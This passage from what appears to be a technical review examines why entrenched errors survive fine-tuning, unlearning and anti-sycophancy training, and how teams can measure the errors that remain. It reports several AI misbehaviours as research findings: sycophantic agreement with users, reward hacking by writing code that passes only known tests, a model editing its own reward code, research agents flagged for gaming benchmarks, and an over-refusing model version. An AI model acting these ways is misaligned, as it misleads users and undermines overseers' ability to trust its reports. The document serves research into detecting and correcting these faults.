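On the larger model, NPO's forgetting score equals the retrained model's, even though a model of that size still named "The Village That Vanished" after NPO. Because the score doesn't detect this error, it can't show that bootstrapping fixed it. The token version of bootstrapping has the same scores as NPO, and the sequence version's scores are only 0.01 higher.

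The evidence about meaning therefore depends on the judge model, and Li and colleagues print contradictory instructions for it. They define 0 as failure and 5 as success, but also tell the judge to give 5 when the answer means the same as the text to be forgotten. They treat bootstrapping's higher similarity scores as an improvement, but under the second instruction higher scores would mean that more of the content had survived.

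In sample answers from the 1-billion-parameter model, the token version responded to a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language by saying that she writes mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect", which is fluent but false. The sequence version produced a garbled sentence that named no language. Both gave new titles in place of "The Village That Vanished". But when asked whether another author's books exist in languages other than English, both still said that they were available in many languages, though they no longer listed them.

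Replacing an answer with a false one may be acceptable when the goal is to remove private data, but not when the goal is to correct a model's mistakes, because it replaces one dominant error with another.

### The cost to general ability

The MUSE benchmark tests the removal of real text, including the Harry Potter books. Li and colleagues measured how well Llama 2 7B could continue passages word for word, how well it answered questions about the books, and how much related knowledge it kept.

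| Method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Retrained without the books | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Bootstrapping, token version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Bootstrapping, sequence version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Bootstrapping reduced the scores in the first two columns to zero, but the model also lost more than 40% of the knowledge it was meant to keep. A model that had never seen the books still scored 0.14 and 0.30, partly because some words are predictable, so a score of zero means the training removed more than what the model learned from the books. SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model, came much closer to the results of retraining.

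The side effects were smaller on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The sequence version lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 26%, about the level of guessing, while its general knowledge score on MMLU fell from 58% to 54%. NPO lowered biology accuracy to 27% but reduced MMLU to 44%. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations instead of penalising text, lowered biology accuracy to 29% and left MMLU at 55%.

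*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the token version on six TOFU models from the Llama and Qwen families. On all six, it had the best combined score for forgetting and retention of the seven methods tuned. But it again harmed knowledge that was meant to be kept. On MUSE's books, the score for that knowledge fell from 67.0 to 46.5, and on WMDP, MMLU fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. The two papers share two authors, so this is not an independent replication, and it doesn't test whether the meaning of the removed answers survived.

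Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost ability by averaging the original model's weights with those of two unlearned models. This raised the books score to 50.9 and MMLU to 54.1% without reducing forgetting on those benchmarks. They also found that good settings for one model or dataset often work poorly on another. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for bootstrapping.

### Flattening the alternatives

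A trainer can try to make the likely answers equally probable instead of penalising them one after another. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that a penalty on one token may simply move its probability to a synonym. Their method takes the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase and pushes the logits of the most likely candidates at those positions towards a single shared value. On Llama 2 7B, with 5% of TOFU to remove, the general-ability score went from 0.628 to 0.624, compared with 0.592 after NPO. Their measure of how closely the model resembles a retrained one was 0.71, against 0.63 for NPO.

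However, meanings can have unequal probabilities even when strings have equal ones. If each of the four answers in the example had a probability of 0.25, the model would still answer English half the time, because two of the four answers mean English.

### Content that returns under sampling

Even when unlearning changes the meaning of the greedy answer, sampling can still produce the old content. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) drew 200 answers per question from unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and checked whether each implied the true TOFU answer. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one answer does.

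| Model | One sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 89% |
| Retrained without the data | 17% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| Partial model collapse | 1.0% | 15% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4% |

The retrained model's 62% must come from guessing, so only the excess over that model's rate is evidence of remaining knowledge. For NPO, that excess is 4 points with one sample and 12 points with 128 samples.

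RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own remedy. Like the sequence version of bootstrapping, it samples answers from the current model in each round, but it adds to the forget set only those that a scoring method identifies as revealing the removed content. The extra penalty therefore applies to that content however it is worded. This avoids the cancellation that comes from penalising all samples equally. On TOFU, RULE caused no loss on the retained material. It helped less on MUSE's news articles, where the leakage score with 16 samples was 0.50, compared with 0.77 for NPO.

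RULE's model gives the right answer in 0.1% of single samples, far below the 17% that a model that has never seen the data gets by guessing. Training has taught RULE's model to avoid the true answer, which may require it to keep some internal trace of what that answer is.

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) object to any training on the sensitive text, because this exposes the text again. Their method, partial model collapse, doesn't need the removed answers as targets. It also leaks far less than NPO, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' test it lowered the score on retained material from 0.369 to 0.235.

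Rewording the question can matter as well as rewording the answer. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared different phrasings of the same questions after SimNPO. Versions with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", gave the removed answer a higher probability than competing phrasings in 68% of comparisons, down from 78% before unlearning, so the training neither created nor eliminated this advantage.

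Information can also remain inside a model after it stops appearing in the model's answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, to recover the removed information. The proposed method, PARS, then trains the model to make the probe fail. This extends the target of removal from strings and meanings to internal representations. However, a probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model would ever use the information in an answer.

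## Sycophancy after attempts to train it away

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. If a user says they think the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, a sycophantic model agrees, although the correct answer is 6. The wrong answer changes with the user's belief, so a developer can't remove the tendency by penalising particular answers.

### Dominance across many prompts

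Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They measure sycophancy as the average probability that the model endorses a user's false belief, across prompts in which the user holds one.

When a prompt states a false belief, agreement is dominant if the responses that endorse the belief have more total probability than the rest. Sycophancy is dominant in a model if agreement is dominant on most such prompts. The average rate of agreement doesn't determine whether sycophancy is dominant, because agreement can be dominant on more or fewer prompts at the same rate. Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.9 on each of 100 prompts. Training that lowers this to 0.6 on every prompt reduces the rate to 60%, but agreement is still dominant on all 100. Training that lowers it to 0.15 on 40 prompts and leaves the others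 unchanged also reduces the rate to 60%, but agreement is then dominant on only 60.

If the average rate of agreement is R, agreement must be dominant on at least a fraction 2R − 1 of the prompts, because the rate is at most 1 on prompts where agreement is dominant and at most one half on the rest. For example, an average rate of 90% means that agreement is dominant on at least 80% of the prompts.

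A model sometimes agrees with a user's error because it makes the same error on its own. If it calculates the divisor as 8 without seeing the user's answer, it will also confirm the user's 8. Asking the same question without the user's opinion distinguishes this kind of mistake from sycophancy.

### How biased feedback builds the tendency

Shapira and colleagues study a model trained to earn reward while staying close to its starting point. If every agreeing response earns Δ more reward than every correcting one, the perfectly trained model satisfies

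odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp( b × Δ )

where b is the strength of the optimisation. This is the same kind of formula as the one for a perfectly trained DPO model, with b in the place of 1/β. The table applies it to three starting points.

| Agreement before training | Feedback slightly favours agreement (b × Δ = 1) | Feedback strongly favours agreement (b × Δ = 5) | Feedback favours correction (b × Δ = −3) |
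|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.99% | 83% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model is effectively protected from sycophancy if it is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. The first row shows that this holds only when optimisation is weak or the reward gap is small. The last row shows that sycophancy can survive feedback that discourages it. A model that initially agrees 99% of the time still agrees 83% of the time after the feedback divides its odds of agreeing by 20.

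Rewards usually vary within each group, so a few extreme rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 10% earn 5. Agreement has the lower average reward, so light training (b = 0.1) reduces it. With b = 1, the responses that earn 5 outweigh all the others, and training increases agreement. A developer who measured sycophancy only after light training could wrongly conclude that stronger training would also reduce it.

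Softmax dynamics explain the size of these shifts, but the feedback determines their direction. If people tend to prefer responses that endorse their views, a reward model trained on their choices will favour agreement too. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop training from increasing sycophancy above the base model's level, so any sycophancy the base model already had remains.

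### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is more specific but more tentative. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal,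 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Several changes can together make a model sycophantic even if none would do so alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal favours correction over agreement by 1.0, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards agreement by 0.4. Any one change leaves correction ahead by 0.6, and any two leave it ahead by 0.2. All three put agreement ahead by 0.2, although testing each change separately would not have found a problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no reward values, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

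On this account, the update brought back a tendency that earlier training had suppressed. Biased feedback caused the return, and softmax dynamics only turned the bias into behaviour.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If that kind of feedback favours agreement, a more sycophantic model should do well, which would make the trial a poor way to detect sycophancy.

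To limit the damage, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Since OpenAI replaced the model instead of retraining it, the episode doesn't show how hard the sycophancy would have been to train away. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

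### Consistency training on sycophantic models

Consistency training uses a model's own outputs as training targets so that it behaves similarly across related prompts or repeated samples. It needs few or no human-written answers, so it is cheap, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute, using 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault.

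The sycophantic models were trained on about 20 examples in which a user proposed a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. "Confirm what the user says" and "check the arithmetic" fit such data equally well, and many models learned something closer to the first. When users proposed wrong answers, the models agreed 77.6% of the time on average, so agreement was more likely than not on at least 55% of the test prompts across all models. The narrow training prompts caused this tendency. Softmax dynamics do not explain why a model would learn one rule rather than the other.

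Other models learned reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests. A third group showed emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. A fourth group relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and consistency training had no systematic effect on them.

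Five of the methods produce new answers to held-out prompts and then fine-tune the model on those answers:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different decoding methods, and a separate model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one in another format.
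- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding attaches the model's own score to its answer.

The other two methods pair a clean prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to produce the same output for both, and activation consistency training (ACT) does the same for its internal activations.

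The table covers models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, then the average change in its rate in percentage points. Greedy self-training is a control that fine-tunes the model on its own greedy answers.

| Method | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 12%, +4.2 | 44%, −2.8 | 45%, 0.0 |
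| Diverse decoding | 42%, −1.7 | 80%, −27.7 | 38%, +0.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | 20%, +4.2 | 44%, −2.0 | 74%, −1.4 |
| Self-refinement | 24%, +7.8 | 80%, −11.6 | 76%, −5.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 24%, +6.0 | 40%, −1.5 | 68%, −1.9 |
| BCT | 35%, +10.0 | 95%, −48.5 | 95%, −17.5 |
| ACT | 10%, +18.8 | 100%, −55.2 | 95%, −17.2 |
| Greedy self-training | 30%, −0.7 | 70%, −7.1 | 80%, −0.8 |

Every method failed to reduce sycophancy in most runs. The percentages count only reductions, so they don't distinguish runs with no change from runs in which sycophancy grew. The distinction matters because some models probably agreed with nearly every wrong answer from the start, so their sycophancy could hardly increase.

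One model also accounts for most of the average increase. With the five methods that produce new answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in its instruction-tuned version. The average increase over all five models was about 4.1 points, so the four models other than the base Llama rose by only about 0.2 on average. Africa and Mani suggest that RLHF had protected the tuned Llama. This is consistent with the GPT-4o episode, because preference training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on the feedback.

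BCT and ACT may have reduced reward hacking partly by damaging the models. Models trained with them scored 26% and 28% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A model that has lost most of its general ability may be unable to cheat or to notice that a user's arithmetic is wrong. The size of the loss is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives much lower scores for the other five methods.

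The pattern also changed with model size. In ten runs per fault on models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased every time, by 23 points on average. Sycophancy fell in four of the ten runs but rose by 8.2 points on average.

### Does choosing high-scoring answers amplify the fault?

The effect of keeping the highest-scoring of several answers depends on whether faulty answers tend to score well. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. Africa and Mani prove that if η never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a single random sample, and drawing more candidates can only keep or raise that likelihood. If η never rises as s rises, both results reverse. This is because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. Developers can estimate η before training as a diagnostic.

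Suppose 20% of a model's answers are faulty, and every faulty answer scores higher than every good one. If the highest-scoring of three candidates is chosen, it will be faulty unless all three are good, so the faulty share rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If faulty answers always score lowest instead, the share falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The self-confidence method scores an answer by its average log-probability, so a dominant error should usually score well. Selecting answers by this score would then be a direct way for softmax dynamics to entrench sycophancy. In most of the cases measured, however, the fault's rate varied by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers, so the selection should make little difference.

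Two further experiments, both on reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, support this conclusion. In the first, using a single candidate reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing from up to 16, and sometimes more. In the second, the reduction roughly doubled when half the answers came from another 8-billion-parameter model, but almost disappeared when half came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to *distribution shift*, meaning the training answers as a whole differ from what the faulty model would normally produce. The greedy control supports this explanation for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, because it reduced both in most runs without choosing among candidates.

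Distribution shift explains the rise in sycophancy less well. Greedy self-training left average sycophancy almost unchanged, while four of the five methods that produce new answers raised it. Africa and Mani conclude that choosing or scoring answers adds to sycophancy. But of those four methods, only self-confidence chooses among several candidates, and diverse decoding, which also does so, slightly lowered average sycophancy. In paired comparisons, only multi-view consistency did significantly worse than the control. Filtering and refinement may contribute in ways the proposition doesn't cover.

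A test with an external reward model gives some evidence that scoring matters. When this model chose the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although it rose by just 1.5 points on average. This resembles the effect of biased feedback that Shapira and colleagues describe and also derive for choosing the best of several samples.

### A common fault with no common wording

Consistency training usually made reward hacking less frequent, which seems to contradict what softmax dynamics would predict. Fine-tuning a model on its greedy answers should strengthen whatever it already does most, and these models cheated about 76% of the time before the training.

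One possible explanation is that the fault was the model's most common type of answer, but no single version of it was the most probable answer. Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.6, spread equally over 20 different tricks, and gives one honest solution with probability 0.4. Each trick has a probability of 0.03, so the honest solution is the most probable answer, and training on that answer reduces cheating. If the model instead expresses agreement in one standard sentence with probability 0.6, that sentence is the most probable answer, and training reinforces it.

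Africa and Mani found a difference of this kind. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward-hacking answers varied widely. They also compared a smaller and a larger Llama model on the same prompts, and the two models' answer distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, a difference between two models is only indirect evidence of how much one model's answers vary. If the explanation were right, greedy self-training should also have increased sycophancy, but on average it didn't.

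### Training a model on its answers without the pressure

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their clean prompts were multiple-choice questions, and the misleading cue was a user's preference for a wrong option. They tested the models on MMLU questions with similar suggestions. BCT did not lower accuracy on the unmodified questions and slightly raised it in two of the larger models.

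Softmax dynamics explain this success well. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is correct, BCT is ordinary SFT on the correct answer. BCT can't correct an answer that the model would get wrong even without the user's influence, and it can train the model to repeat that mistake more reliably.

Africa and Mani attribute their opposite result to the starting models. Irpan's group began with ordinary models whose original answers were usually not sycophantic, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to clean prompts often were too. This explanation doesn't fit the greatest-common-divisor task very well, because the clean prompt in their printed example asks for a divisor without mentioning a user's answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. The loss of general ability could be part of the reason instead.

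An experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that the better answer is often available inside the model. Irpan and colleagues replaced the model's internal activations as it processed a prompt containing a misleading suggestion with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

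The study also tested DPO, with the clean-prompt answer as the preferred response and the answer given under pressure as the rejected one. DPO worked extremely well on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but was the worst of the tested methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SFT on answers from an older, weaker model did worse than BCT almost everywhere. Training and testing both used only wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user prefers would also have scored well.

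### What automated researchers achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for better training methods. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its benchmark scores and tried again. The rules barred the agents from training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

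The agents trained Qwen3.5-2B to be less sycophantic, and 98% of their methods taught the model to reproduce its own non-sycophantic answers. Three benchmarks covered factual questions, feedback on users' work, and accounts of personal conflicts in which the writer may be at fault. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed, using a geometric mean across the benchmarks. The table compares the best results when Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change.

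| Permitted methods | Overall | Feedback | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT on public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT with self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction on method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

If the figures in each row describe the same model, the geometric mean implies that the best method closed only about 8% of the gap on factual questions. Of the three benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing whether a model agrees with a user against the evidence, so most of that problem remained. The overall figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best of many noisy measurements.

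Chen and colleagues reprint a research proposal that allows a rough comparison. It reports that the earlier consistency training raised how often Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer, from 48.9% of questions to about 62%. That also closes about a quarter of the gap.

In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model can be given the question without the user's pressure, and the model in training is trained to match the copy's probabilities for every token. In the simplest form, the gradient on the logit of token k is p(k) − q(k), where p is the probability from the model in training and q is the copy's. SFT on answers sampled from the copy has the same gradient on average, so this gradient alone doesn't explain why self-distillation did so much better. Full probabilities are a less noisy target than single samples. Some versions also train on responses that the model begins, which avoids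 the mismatch caused by teacher forcing. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The best unrestricted method also improved the copy before using it as the teacher, by shifting its internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy.

For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For sycophancy, this benchmark tested whether the model accepted false assumptions when a user kept pushing back. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, including some whose training data imitated a benchmark, but Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as a best method.

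In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B against ten safety problems at once, using an automated audit in which one AI model plays a difficult user and another judges the conversation. The best version that passed every check closed 16.7% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion. Another version closed 64.5%, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

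In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on overall alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The score combines ten faults, so it doesn't show how sycophantic either version was.

### When the tendency has already spread

Training against sycophancy may not undo other behaviour that grew out of it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming them, starting with agreement with users' political views. A small proportion of the time, the models then edited the code that calculated their own reward, which no task had taught them to do. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate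 it.

Softmax dynamics explain why retraining makes sycophantic answers less likely on the training prompts, but not how far the change spreads to other tasks. The tampering was also rare from the start, so it is an example of an unlikely behaviour surviving correction rather than a dominant error.

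## How to find the errors that survived training

A team can measure survival directly by recording the model's top answer to a fixed set of questions before and after training. This requires only questions with known correct answers. Most of the studies described so far report averages instead.

### Counting the survivors

Before training, the team runs the starting model on every probe prompt with greedy decoding and records each answer, its probability and whether it is right. After training, the team repeats the prompts with the same system prompt, chat template and decoding settings. Changing the template can change a model's confidence even when the weights stay the same. The *survival rate* is the share of initially wrong top answers that are still the top answer after training.

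Suppose the team uses 1,000 prompts and gets these counts:

| Top answer before training | Same wrong answer after | Different wrong answer after | Right answer after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 40 | 80 | 300 |
| Right | – | 20 | 680 | 700 |

The model's top answer was wrong on 300 of 1,000 prompts before training and on 240 afterwards, so the error rate fell from 30% to 24%. But 180 of the original 300 errors (60%) survived, and they make up three quarters of the remaining errors. This can't be worked out from the two error rates alone, because they are compatible with any survival rate from zero to 80%.

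If the prompts are a random sample of the questions the team cares about, the 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points at 95% confidence. With 100 prompts and 30 initial errors, the margin would be more than 17 points.

The team also needs a baseline. In the three models that Proskurina and colleagues compared, at least 42% to 64% of errors survived general tuning that did not target the test questions. A survival rate of 60% after corrective training could therefore mean that the corrections did almost nothing. Training a second copy of the model on the same data without the corrections would show how many errors survive anyway. Reporting results separately for prompts in the training data and for reworded versions of them also helps. If errors survive only on the reworded prompts, the model has learned the correction too narrowly.

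The stored probabilities show whether a surviving error is getting weaker or stronger. In the Australian example, Sydney survives whether training lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.47 or raises it to 0.71. More of the same training may correct the error if its probability fell, but will probably make it worse if its probability rose.

### Greedy answers and repeated samples

Greedy decoding is the natural first choice for short answers because it needs one run per prompt and has no sampling noise. With longer answers, it can miss the most probable text. Comparing exact strings makes a reworded error look like a new one, as in the unlearning example about the author who writes in English.

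Repeated sampling can handle different wordings of the same answer if the team groups the samples by meaning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the greedy answer with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5, and treats two answers as equivalent if a language-inference model finds that each implies the other. A team can use the same test to group samples and treat the largest group as the model's top answer. Repeated sampling is also the practical choice for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of a final answer is then the total over all the reasoning texts that lead to it.

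The drawback is that it takes many samples to tell which of two close answers is more likely. After one step of SFT in the Australian example, Sydney has a probability of 0.47 and Canberra 0.38. With ten samples, Canberra comes out ahead about 31% of the time, and the team would then wrongly record the error as corrected.

Each sample adds one to Sydney's lead with probability 0.47 and subtracts one with probability 0.38. After n samples, the lead averages 0.09n, with a standard deviation of about 0.92√n. It therefore takes about 450 samples for Sydney to come out ahead 98% of the time. At the original probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, fewer than 30 samples are enough.

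Halving the gap between the probabilities of two answers roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to tell which is more likely, and the gap is small on prompts where training has nearly succeeded. A team can take fewer samples overall by drawing 30 for every prompt and more only where two answers appear about equally often. If the answers are single tokens and the team can see the model's output probabilities, one run gives both probabilities exactly.

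Sampling can also make a model appear to improve if the team builds its probe set from observed failures. Suppose a model answers each prompt wrongly 30% of the time, and the team keeps the prompts it failed on the first attempt. On a second attempt, the same model will answer about 70% of them correctly without any training. The team can avoid this by rerunning the starting model on the selected prompts and using those results as the "before" figures.

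### Following an error during training

Tracking log-probabilities, as Ren and Sutherland did, shows when an error becomes more or less likely, so a team can stop or change a run early. To follow a dominant error, the team would track the correct answer, the original wrong answer, rewordings of that wrong answer, and the model's current greedy answer. If the first three all become less likely while the greedy answer becomes more likely, the team should read the greedy answer.

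The rewordings matter because a penalty acts most strongly on the exact text in the training data. Ren and Sutherland found that rejected responses lost probability faster during DPO than rewordings of them did. Tracking only the original wording would therefore exaggerate how much the error has weakened.

If one chatbot writes all the rewordings, their probabilities may reflect its writing style more than the error. In the same experiments, training on one response written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT responses, even when their meanings were very different. Using several authors reduces this risk.

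### When the judge makes the same mistake

A person or a model has to mark free-text answers. A judge model with the reference answer mainly has to compare two texts. Without the reference answer, it relies on its own knowledge and may accept an error that it would make itself.

Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of them. If a judge shared that proportion of the 180 surviving errors, it would mark about 17 correct. The overlap could well be larger for a judge from the same model family.

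A judge can also mark a right answer as wrong. If the model gives the same answer after training, that answer is counted as a surviving error. Checking all 180 apparent surviving errors by hand is feasible and removes most of these cases.

### Why uncertainty scores miss stable errors

Developers also want to find errors on questions for which they have no answer key, and many detection methods look for uncertainty. *Semantic entropy*, one of the best known, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread:

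H = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

P(m) is the share of samples with meaning m. If ten samples split six to four between two meanings, H is 0.67. If all ten agree, H is zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

Researchers usually score detectors that use uncertainty to find errors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models repeated many false names as consistently as true ones, so agreement between samples no longer indicated accuracy.

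Tan and colleagues tested detectors separately on errors that varied between samples and on *self-consistent errors*, where the greedy answer and all 15 samples expressed the same wrong answer. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
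| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same classifier, plus one on a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because the researchers chose errors that stayed the same across samples. The results for methods that don't depend on repeated sampling are more informative. These methods also did worse, so the errors resemble correct answers in other ways too.

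Adding a second model helped because different models seldom share stable errors. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the best second model was Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from another family. It raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, and a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845.

An error can be dominant without being self-consistent in this strict sense. At a temperature of 0.5, Sydney's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.83, but all 15 samples would still agree only about 6% of the time. The test picks out the most entrenched errors, which seem to persist as models grow. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

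The share of errors that are identical in every sample depends on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were identical in all ten samples. Among the confident errors that Huang and colleagues sampled, the share was 68.4%. The 2026 paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which would make the existing detectors useful again.

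### Checks before training

Before training begins, the list of initial errors shows what the training data must cover. For each wrong top answer, the team can check whether the data contain the right answer. For preference training, they can also check whether the wrong answer appears as a rejected response, since DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of answers outside the pair.

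For SFT data, the team can also test whether the starting model lacks a fact or confidently believes something else. Xue and colleagues treat a fact as missing when fewer than two of ten attempts are right and picking the most confident of five attempts does little better. The distinction affects the remedy because further pretraining helped mainly with missing knowledge.

For preference pairs, the reference model's log-probabilities show how far the wrong response is ahead, and therefore how low the pair's DPO loss must go before the ranking flips. DPO needs these log-probabilities anyway, so the check takes almost no extra compute. For example, with β = 0.1, if similar runs usually end at a loss of about 0.50, pairs in which the wrong response leads by more than 4.3 nats are likely to stay misranked. This is only a rough guide, because 0.50 is an average and the loss varies widely between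 pairs.

The CHES score from the refusal experiments ranks pairs by how much probability their preferred responses are likely to lose. Computing it takes one pass of the data through the model and no training. But the score does not show which responses will gain the lost probability, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to describe in general. The share of pairs that is safe to keep may also differ between datasets. Training briefly on the highest-scoring pairs and then reading the new greedy answers would address both problems.

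If the training method selects the model's high-scoring answers, the team can check whether faulty answers tend to score higher by sampling answers, sorting them into ten groups by score and measuring the share of faulty answers in each group. Africa and Mani plot these shares for reward hacking in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where they ranged from 47% to 56%. Even if the share had risen steadily with the score, choosing the best of three answers would have raised the share of faulty answers by only 2 or 3 percentage points, because the best of three random answers scores at the 75th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for a single answer.

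A steep curve is a useful warning. In a smaller Llama model where the curve did slope, it correctly predicted the effect of selection. A flat curve doesn't mean training is safe, because distribution shift can still make a fault more common.

### Forecasting faults from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it will make a model more prone to a given fault, such as sycophancy or deception. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The correct answer is yes if the fault increases significantly and by more than it usually shifts when the model is trained on harmless data.

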